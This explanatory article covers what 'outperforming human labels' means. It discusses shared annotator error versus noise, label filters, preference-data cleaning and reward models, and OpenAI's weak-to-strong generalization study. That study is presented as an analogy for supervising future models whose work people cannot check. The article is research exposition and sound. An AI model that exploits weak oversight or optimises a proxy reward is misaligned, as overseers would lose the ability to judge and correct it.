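# What is measured when models trained on filtered labels outperform human labels

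## What is compared when a model is said to beat human labels

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with the answers people want it to give. These answers are called labels, such as "spam" for an email, "contradicts" for a pair of sentences, or 60 out of 100 for the severity of a complaint. The people who write the labels are called annotators. Some are subject experts, and many are crowdworkers, whom an online platform pays by the task. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels, and the model then labels new examples by itself.

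To test a model, researchers hold back some examples and compare its answers on them with gold labels, the labels they treat as correct. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes gold labels as the product of a rigorous process such as consensus among experts or extensive quality control. That is expensive, so researchers often use the average or majority vote of several annotators instead. If a gold label is wrong, a correct answer from a model or a person counts as an error.

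For open-ended work, such as a chatbot's replies, nobody can write down a single right answer. Instead, annotators compare two replies and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. The usual method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), assumes that each reply has a hidden strength r. The chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is then 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Training picks the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Researchers use a judge model for evaluation instead, scoring other models by its verdicts.

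*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces the idea that a model might do better than the people it learned from to work by Paul Meehl in 1954 and Lewis Goldberg in 1970. Meehl compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple formulas. Goldberg found that a simple model fitted to experts' predictions, with no access to the right answers, could still beat those experts.

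### Four claims that go by one name

"Outperforms human labels" can mean any of the following:

- The model's answers beat those of an individual annotator.
- A model trained on filtered labels beats one trained on the raw human labels. A filter is a rule that keeps some labelled examples for training and drops the rest.
- A model trained on filtered labels beats one trained on ground truth, meaning the labels an experimenter treats as the true answers, such as a dataset's answer key.
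- A judge, human or machine, prefers the model's outputs.

Calderon and colleagues propose a precise test for comparing a model with an individual annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each example, whether the model's label or that person's agrees better with the other people's labels. A tie counts as a success for both. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them in a significance test. Because a model costs less than a person, the test first subtracts an allowance of 0.1 to 0.2 from the person's success rate, so a model can pass even if it does slightly worse than the people it would replace. They tried six models, including GPT-4o, and on nine of ten datasets at least one passed with some form of prompt.

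Researchers now use the test to vet judge models. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applies it with three graduate students as annotators. The judge model has the advantage over one student on a question when its score is closer than that student's to the mean of the other two students' scores.

This procedure does not refer to the intended target, which is what the people who commissioned the labels wanted them to record. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model does best on their test by reproducing the annotators' majority vote or, for numerical labels, their mean. A model with a perfect score therefore repeats any mistakes the majority makes.

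Older claims of "superhuman" performance also had cruder problems. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which the best systems outscored the human baseline in six. On almost all of the tests, the humans answered only a sample of the questions, while the systems answered all of them. On the yes/no test BoolQ, the humans answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of the total. In SQuAD1.1, a reading-comprehension test, the human score came from comparing one arbitrary annotator's answers with those of the other annotators. This method probably understates what people can do.

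Xu and colleagues argue that agreement among fallible annotators can show that a model is more accurate than they are. Annotators who often disagree cannot all be right most of the time, so their rate of agreement sets an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy. The model's rate of agreement with the majority label sets a lower bound on its own accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with five annotators per item, the upper bound for people was 0.904 and the lower bound for a model called SemBERT was 0.919.

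The floor depends on the assumption that, where the majority label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. This is plausible if the majority's mistakes are accidents. It is much less plausible if the annotators share a misconception and the model learned from them. The model will then tend to repeat their mistake, and its agreement with them will overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues confirmed the assumption on two counting tasks with known answers and recommend collecting a few true answers wherever possible to check it.

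Some study designs make it impossible for a model to beat human labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scores models by their accuracy against labels from human experts, so a model can at best match the experts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, scores every classifier against the majority vote of human annotators. The paper acknowledges that this penalizes any classifier whose boundary for hate speech differs from people's, even if the classifier's boundary is better.

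Claims about filtered labels concern training data. They compare a model trained on filtered labels with one trained on raw labels, so the comparison need not include any person's answers. If the first model scores higher, the filtered set was better training data for that test, but the score does not show why. The filter may have removed mistakes, kept the easy examples, or made choices that happen to match the habits of whoever made the gold labels. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), on spotting distorted patterns of thought in text, makes a related comparison, using labels written by a language model instead of filtered ones. In one configuration, a model trained on these labels improved by 33.1 percent over its baseline, while a model trained on the human labels improved by 16.1 percent over its own baseline. The paper attributes the difference to the greater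 consistency of the machine's labels, but a labeller who applies the same wrong rule every time is also consistent. The paper also calls its human labels "golden", so a reader could describe the same result as beating human labels or as beating ground truth.

In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), training on filtered labels for chess puzzles beat training on the official answers, even though the official answers were also used to score the test. A small model supplied the labels, and a filter kept those it rated most likely to be correct. A larger model trained on them solved 44.1 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 39.9 percent after training on the same number of puzzles with official answers and 38.1 percent with unfiltered labels. Putting the official answers back into the filtered set gave 43.6 percent, so most of the gain came from which puzzles the filter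 kept, and very little from better answers. A result like this is good evidence about how to choose training data, but poor evidence that the labels were more accurate than the official answers. It also has no direct bearing on human error, because no person wrote any of the small model's labels.

A judge's preference shows that the outputs suit that judge. When the judge is a reward model, part of the result is expected, because developers trained the chatbot to raise that model's score. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives and describes the annotators' choices as a noisy reflection of the replies' hidden strengths. More comparisons will average out that noise, but not a preference that most annotators share, such as liking a confident tone whether or not the reply is correct, because the model counts that preference as part of a reply's strength.

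### Target, shared error and noise

All four claims depend on what a label contains. A simple model splits it into three parts:

label = intended target + shared error + annotator noise

Averaging many labels cancels annotator noise, which is error that varies from one annotator or occasion to another. It doesn't remove shared error, which most annotators make in the same direction.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide error more finely, using an approach adapted from psychological testing and survey research. They separate error that belongs to the item, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone, from error that belongs to the annotator, such as a habit of strictness, and from momentary error caused by tiredness or distraction. The first is shared error, and the other two are noise unless the annotators' habits bias their labels in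 the same direction. In 500 sentence pairs with four annotators each, they found that error rates varied more between items than between annotators or occasions, and that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. However, they counted a label as wrong when it differed from the consensus, so these figures leave out any mistake that all four annotators made.

The intended target is often less definite than it is in the equation. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators marked sentences that contained evaluative language. The researchers struggled to assess the labels because they could not tell whether an annotator had reacted to an explicit evaluation or an implied one. They conclude that guidelines must state which counts. All the annotators were also non-native speakers of English, a shared trait that could lead them to make the same errors.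 For value judgements, it is also unclear whose intentions define the target.

For numerical labels, the usual measure of error is the squared distance from the target. Since noise averages to zero, the expected squared error separates into two terms:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

In this equation, the bias is the shared error and the variance is the spread of the noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, speaking to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, called the equation trivial and yet extremely important, because noise counts in it the same way bias does. He also pointed out that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several employees and looking at how much their answers differ. At one insurance company, executives expected differences of about 10 percent between underwriters, but the actual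 figure was closer to 55 percent. The same method can show that a new set of labels is less noisy than the old one, but showing that it is no more biased requires some independent information about the target.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants complaints scored for severity from 0 to 100, and it intends a certain complaint to score 60. Its annotators are too lenient and give it an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Their shared error is −10, so the expected squared error of one annotator is 10² + 20² = 500. The root-mean-square error is the square root of that, about 22.4.

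A model that learns the annotators' average outputs 50. It has removed all of the noise but kept all of the shared error, so it misses the target by 10. Another model has drifted, meaning its judgements have moved systematically away from the intended target. It outputs 42 and misses by 18. This error is still smaller than the single annotator's 22.4, although the model is further from the target than the average of the annotators it learned from.

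| Who gives the score | Error against the target (60) | Error against the annotators' average (50) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator (root-mean-square) | 22.4 | 20 |
| Model that answers 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Model that answers 42 | 18 | 8 |
| Model that answers 60 | 0 | 10 |

The right-hand column approximates what a researcher sees when the other annotators supply the gold labels. In that column, the drifted model scores better than a model that gives exactly the right answer, and both score better than the typical annotator.

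Whether the model beats the annotators also depends on the measure of error. If the annotators' scores follow a bell curve, a single annotator's score is closer to 60 than the drifted model's about 57 percent of the time. The model has lower squared error only because the annotators are sometimes very far off.

A model's higher score can therefore have two explanations, and both can hold at once. The model may have learned the annotators' judgement without their random error (noise removal), or it may have learned a different target (drift), with scoring that either doesn't detect the difference or rewards it. Suppose a filter in the example drops every label above 64, which is about a quarter of them. The standard deviation of the remaining labels falls from 20 to about 15, so the filter has removed a good deal of noise. But their average also falls from 50 to about 42, so a model that learns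 it ends up 8 points further from the target than one that learns the unfiltered average.

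## How combining and filtering labels removes annotator noise

Early evidence that a model can outperform the person it imitates comes from *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), which reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The criterion for accuracy was each patient's actual diagnosis, either psychotic or neurotic.

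For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the diagnoses. He then correlated both the ratings and the formula's outputs with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. Formulas fitted to half of the patients were more accurate than the psychologists in 86 percent of comparisons on the other half. Even formulas fitted to a tenth of the patients were more accurate in 72 percent of comparisons.

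An equation from research on judgement shows where this small gain comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well the psychologist's own formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas, so it is high when the psychologist weighs the scores correctly. C reflects valid insight that a linear formula misses, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. Replacing the psychologist with their own formula sets Rₛ to 1, which removes the second term. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. Perfect consistency therefore raises the correlation by about 0.07, and losing the insight lowers it by a little under 0.05.

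G does not change, because if a psychologist gives one score too much weight, so does the formula. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a model built from their judgements will misuse it too. In his own data, averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation with the diagnoses to 0.35 but raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, which suggests that the psychologists mostly misjudged the scores in the same way. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings reached 0.33, so modelling added nothing once averaging had removed the noise. The best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

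Later researchers call this technique judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. The models beat the people in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the intervals overlap. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions and concluded that a key problem is that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

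### Majority votes

With several annotators, voting removes noise without any model. Suppose that annotators answer yes/no questions, that each is right 80 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

With five votes the figure is 94.2 percent, and with enough votes it approaches 100.

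Suppose instead that the annotators share a misconception that makes all of them wrong on 10 percent of the items. They make independent mistakes on the other items, and each annotator is 80 percent accurate overall.

| Votes per item | All mistakes independent | Shared misconception on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
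| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

The first few votes help in both cases, so a team that sees accuracy improve as it adds annotators cannot conclude that they share no misconceptions. Agreement rates are even more misleading, because a shared misconception raises them. Two annotators with the misconception agree on 82 percent of the items, compared with 68 percent for two equally accurate annotators whose mistakes are all independent. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project to mark names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, which raised their agreement.

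### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight annotators by their reliability without knowing any of the right answers. They developed it for patient records, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently. The procedure works as follows:

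1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category. This gives a table of error rates for every annotator, and an estimate of how common each category is.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the true labels. For each category an item could belong to, multiply how common the category is by the chance that each annotator would have given the label they gave. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
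4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of the third step in which 20 percent of items belong to category 1 and 80 percent to category 2. Two mediocre annotators label an item category 1, and a better one labels it category 2. If the item belongs to category 1, the probabilities of these three labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1, respectively. If it belongs to category 2, they are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8.

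category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After rescaling, category 2 has a probability of 89 percent, even though two of the three annotators chose category 1. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but it would still have a probability of about 66 percent if both categories were equally common.

The method also prevents annotators who label at random from affecting the result, and it makes someone who reliably gives the wrong answer to yes/no questions as useful as someone who is always right. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdworkers' judgements of which sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per item. It gave most items a label with high certainty, including items with words that had produced low agreement among trained annotators. The crowdworkers' labels cost less than half as much as the conventional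 approach.

That certainty depends on the assumption that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known, because multiplying the chances together is valid only in that case. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied departures from this assumption in medicine, where two tests may go wrong on the same patients. If two annotators make the same mistakes, the procedure counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. It then overestimates their accuracy, gives them more weight, and assigns higher probability to the labels they both got wrong.

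### Filters based on agreement, confidence and loss

A filter drops doubtful labels instead of outvoting them. The simplest kind collects several labels per item and keeps the items on which the annotators agree. In the example with independent mistakes, requiring three annotators to agree keeps 52 percent of the items. If the gold labels are correct, purity (the share of kept labels that match the gold label) is 98.5 percent, compared with 89.6 percent for a majority vote on all the items.

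With the shared misconception, the same filter keeps 73 percent of the items, and their purity is 86.2 percent, slightly worse than the 86.9 percent from a majority vote without filtering. Annotators agree on the items they all get wrong, so the filter drops none of these items, and their share of the data rises from 10 to 13.6 percent. The filter also drops items on which people disagree because they hold different values, even though neither label is necessarily a mistake.

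Other filters need only one label per item, because they compare it with a model's prediction. In confident learning, researchers split the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one part and use it to predict the labels of the part left out. They repeat this for each part, so every item gets a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on that item. They then set a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that category on items labelled with it. Suppose emails labelled "spam" get an average spam probability of 0.7. An email labelled "not spam" with a spam probability of 0.85 is above the threshold, so the method counts it as probably mislabelled and drops it.

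Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's category. Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous sentence pairs are mislabeled more often, which suggests that this assumption is often false.

Loss-based filters keep only the items that have a low loss early in training. The loss on an item is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the item's label, so the loss is high when that probability is low. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions, so a wrong label that fits no pattern has a high loss early in training.

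Dropping labels with high loss works well against random slips, but less well against mistakes that annotators share, because a model can learn those. Suppose annotators label 100 sarcastic reviews, and 90 of the labels wrongly say "positive". A classifier that can recognise these reviews but has no other information about them will learn to give "positive" a probability of about 0.9. The loss is then about 0.1 on the wrong labels and 2.3 on the right ones. The filter will remove the ten correct labels and keep the 90 wrong ones, and a model trained on the remaining labels will be more confident in the mistake. Some newer filters use the labelling model's internal states instead of its output probabilities.

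### Cleaning preference data

Usually only one annotator compares the two replies in each pair, so there is no agreement to measure. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that measuring a close preference to within 10 percentage points would take between 28 and 97 annotations per pair, depending on how close the preference is and how much confidence is needed. They propose training a reward model on all the pairs, then using its scores to filter them. The pairs with the largest reward margin, which is the gap between the two replies' scores, are kept to train a second reward model.

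Lin and colleagues tested this on a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They measured how often GPT-4 rated the trained chatbot's reply above the one the annotators had chosen. With a Llama 2 chatbot, this win rate was 89.8 percent when the filter kept the top 60 percent of pairs, 80.1 percent with the full data, and 80.5 percent with the best random subset. With two other models, the best filtered subsets beat the full data by 5 and 11 points. Performance fell when the filter kept too little data, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

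However, the filtered reward models predicted human annotators' choices in the test set about as accurately as the others did, only with more confidence. The higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that the filter brought the reward model closer to the annotators' judgement. The filter also favours pairs on which GPT-4 and the annotators agree. In a sample that GPT-4 relabelled, its labels matched the human ones 83 percent of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

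Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, some labeled by humans and some by a language model. They trained a Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset and scored its replies with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods, where higher is better.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
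|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs only if all six reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs with the lowest reward margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

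Removing pairs by majority vote of the six reward models worked best on all four datasets. Removing a pair was usually better than reversing its label. If the rejected labels were simply wrong, reversing them should have worked at least as well, because it corrects the mistake and keeps the example. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the rejected pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that the problem was often the prompt. Some prompts were vague, and others asked for product descriptions without providing any data. Some of the rejected labels were correct.

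The result for unanimous votes also makes it hard to attribute the gains to removing wrong labels. Pairs that all six reward models reject should be among the most likely to have wrong labels. Yet removing only these pairs cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score almost in half, while removing every pair that most of the models reject, including these, raised it by a third. Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data has no ground truth, so they could not measure how many wrong labels a method caught or how many correct ones it removed.

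Developers can also leave all the labels in and adjust the training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that annotators first form a genuine preference and that something, such as a distraction, then sometimes reverses the label. If p is the chance that the recorded label matches a genuine preference and ε is the chance of a reversal for that pair, then:

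chance of the recorded label = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

A small model estimates ε for each pair from features such as the length of the replies. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no effect on training, and a higher ε moves training towards the opposite label.

To test this, they reversed up to 40 percent of the labels in two datasets and measured how well the trained models predicted the original labels on new pairs. With 40 percent of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, their method was 70.8 percent accurate, compared with 54.1 percent for the next best method and 51.9 percent for ordinary DPO. This test favoured their method because they chose which labels to reverse using the same kinds of features that the method uses to detect reversals. When they left the labels alone, their method was still more accurate than ordinary DPO, at 73.1 against 68.2 percent. But its replies were no better, beating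 the starting model's 66.9 percent of the time, against 67.0 percent for ordinary DPO.

The method estimates both p and ε from the same labels. If annotators consistently choose longer replies, they may really prefer them, or they may be choosing carelessly because long replies are tiring to read. Both explanations would produce the same labels, so the method could treat a real preference as error and "correct" it.

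### Replacing a human label with a model's alternative

All these methods work with the answers that annotators gave. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, instead allow a model to suggest better ones. They start with prompts and example answers of uneven quality. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
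2. Have each model write new answers for the half it was not trained on. On its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes in the examples.
3. Ask an annotator to compare the old answer with the new one, and replace the old one if the annotator prefers the new one. A cap on replacements, 15 percent of the examples in most experiments, limits the change in each round.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the updated examples.

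Most of their experiments used a small language model in place of the human annotators, to write the original answers and to make the comparisons. With the same amount of unreliable feedback, label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, which covered school mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. For mathematics and database queries, they scored the models against known answers, so these gains were in accuracy.

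Ye and colleagues also tried it with people, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to make each comparison. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another later replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Refinement again did better than DPO, though here GPT-4o was the judge.

The comparisons are essential, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking anyone to compare them. They argue that the examples will improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones, but an annotator can pick the better answer more than half the time overall and still fail to do so on a whole class of items. If the annotator shares the original writer's misconception, the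 wrong answer will stay in the data however many times a model suggests the right one.

### Why shared error survives

The same set of labels can fit more than one account of the truth. Suppose annotators seem to be right on 80 percent of yes/no questions. Their labels would be the same if every true answer were reversed and they were wrong 80 percent of the time. Dawid and Skene's procedure arrives at the first account because it starts from the majority's answers. That starting point is sensible for the data as a whole, but the majority may be wrong on some kinds of item.

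If four out of five annotators share a misconception about 10 percent of the items, a majority vote gives those items the wrong label. Suppose the four are right about everything else and the fifth is always right. Measured against the majority labels, the four are 100 percent accurate and the fifth is 90 percent accurate, and repeating the steps doesn't change this. The procedure therefore rates the best annotator as the worst, and it applies that rating to every item the annotator labels, including those the misconception doesn't affect. A filter that drops unreliable annotators would drop the fifth one first.

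Better results require information from outside the labels, such as Goldberg's diagnoses. Ye and colleagues used a comparer with access to the right answers to choose between old and new solutions to math problems. The refined examples became about as accurate as a model trained on the correct solutions, and sometimes more accurate.

Noise can even be useful when there is outside information. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove their bias only if the decisions were noisy enough. If a recruiter never hires applicants from a certain college, the records contain no evidence of how well they would have done. A less consistent recruiter hires a few of them, and an algorithm that also sees how those people performed can learn that the recruiter was wrong. Filtering out these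 hires as inconsistent would remove the only evidence of the bias.

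## Students that outperform the weak supervisors who trained them

Outside information that corrects a shared error can also come from the model being trained. A large language model is pretrained to predict vast amounts of text before it is trained on labels, so it may already contain more information about a task than the labeller has. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company OpenAI, tested whether a large pretrained model could outperform a less capable model that supplied all its labels.

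Developers train chatbots on human judgements, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run. Nobody could test that situation directly, so Burns and colleagues tested an analogous one, using a small model in place of the human labeller and a large model in place of the future system.

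### Three models and the gap between them

Each experiment trains three models on the same task:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model. It trains on ground truth and then labels a fresh set of examples, making many mistakes.
2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model. It trains only on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model. It trains on ground truth, and its score stands for the best the larger model can do.

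The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their scores on test examples with known answers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 when a student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. It can exceed 1, as it would for the filtered chess labels that Uzunoğlu and colleagues found more useful than the official answers.

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6 percent of the test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier built on a much better image model called DINO. It reached 64.2 percent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent with the true ones:

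PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.415

A smaller DINO model reached only 60.7 percent with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at about 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7 percent. PGR is therefore useful for comparing methods of training the same student, but can mislead when the students differ.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes/no language questions, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students almost always beat their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

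With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a confidence loss to the training objective raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, describes the simplest form of this loss as averaging each label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40 percent and the student gives it 80 percent. The student's answer rounds to 100 percent, and with equal weights the new training target is 70 percent. The student's confidence has changed the label from "no" to "yes".

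The confidence loss uses no information about the right answer, so it reinforces a student's confident mistakes as well as its corrections. It helps when the student's predictions are more accurate than the labels. In EleutherAI's replication, a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and the student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average advantage was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of about this size.

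EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. This didn't consistently help. They suggest that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever rule it learns most readily, whether or not that rule is related to the task. That would be pure drift, since each round would weaken the only link to the supervisor's labels.

Simple filters did poorly in these experiments. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each category on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate but not when they were 70 to 80 percent accurate. EleutherAI dropped the 10 percent of examples whose labels disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal activations, and got worse results than with no filter. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong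 Generalization?* (2025) gives a possible reason from work on mathematics problems, where removing wrong labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions and so leave the student weak on hard ones.

Results for chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move, were more mixed. Students recovered over 40 percent of the gap when they were slightly larger than their supervisors, but almost none of it when the supervisor was very small. A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next, worked better than having the smallest model label data for the largest directly.

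The weakest results came from reward modelling, the task closest to training a chatbot. Students had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, and they usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. First training the students on the text of the replies, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points.

The "ground truth" for this task was human preference data. The ceiling model learned from people's choices, and the test scored all three models on how well they predicted such choices. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student predicted the annotators' choices as well as a model trained directly on their labels. If annotators tend to prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, a student that ignored tone would score lower.

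Random mistakes in the test labels matter less, because they shrink the numerator and denominator of PGR by the same proportion. Suppose the true accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling are 60, 70 and 80 percent, and someone flips a random 20 percent of the test labels. The measured accuracies become 56, 62 and 68 percent, and PGR is still 0.5. Annotator noise in the test set is therefore unlikely to explain the low PGR in reward modelling.

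### Which mistakes the student copies

A student trained on a supervisor's labels gets a better training score by copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should become a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of 0. They found signs of this even in short training runs. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the true answers.

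Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze linear models in which student and supervisor have the same abilities and train in the same way. The student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of labels falls in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little about the task, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's errors. More labels can therefore make the student worse, whereas more labels from noisy annotators should make it better.

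Agreement between the student and its supervisor is further evidence of copying. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on 70 percent of questions. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On yes/no questions, this can happen only if the supervisor also makes more than half of the student's mistakes.

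Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss made students copy the supervisor even less, mainly on the questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

To find out which kinds of error get through, they made artificial labels for a set of science questions and trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features:

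- When they reversed correct labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels.
- When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce it exactly, the student barely improved on it.
- When they took a supervisor of this second kind and reversed some of its labels at random, the student recovered to about the accuracy the supervisor had before the reversals.

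The labels in the third experiment had both random and systematic errors, and training removed only the random ones. This shows how a student can outperform its training labels without correcting any of their systematic errors.

Label accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of student accuracy. In another test, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students quickly learned mistakes that fell on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to pick up, but when the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

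Asking a weak model the same question repeatedly would not average out its errors, so they differ from annotator noise. A student trained on the model's labels can still avoid learning some of these errors if they follow no pattern that the student picks up easily.

### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues say their results could be too optimistic because their experiments differ from the future problem in two ways. Both differences also matter for models that learn from human labels today.

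"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the first concern imitation saliency. Pretraining teaches a language model a great deal about what people think and say, so it may easily predict a human labeller's mistakes. GPT-4's pretraining didn't specifically teach it to predict a small language model's mistakes. An extreme test of this concern added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to about 0.05, from about 0.8.

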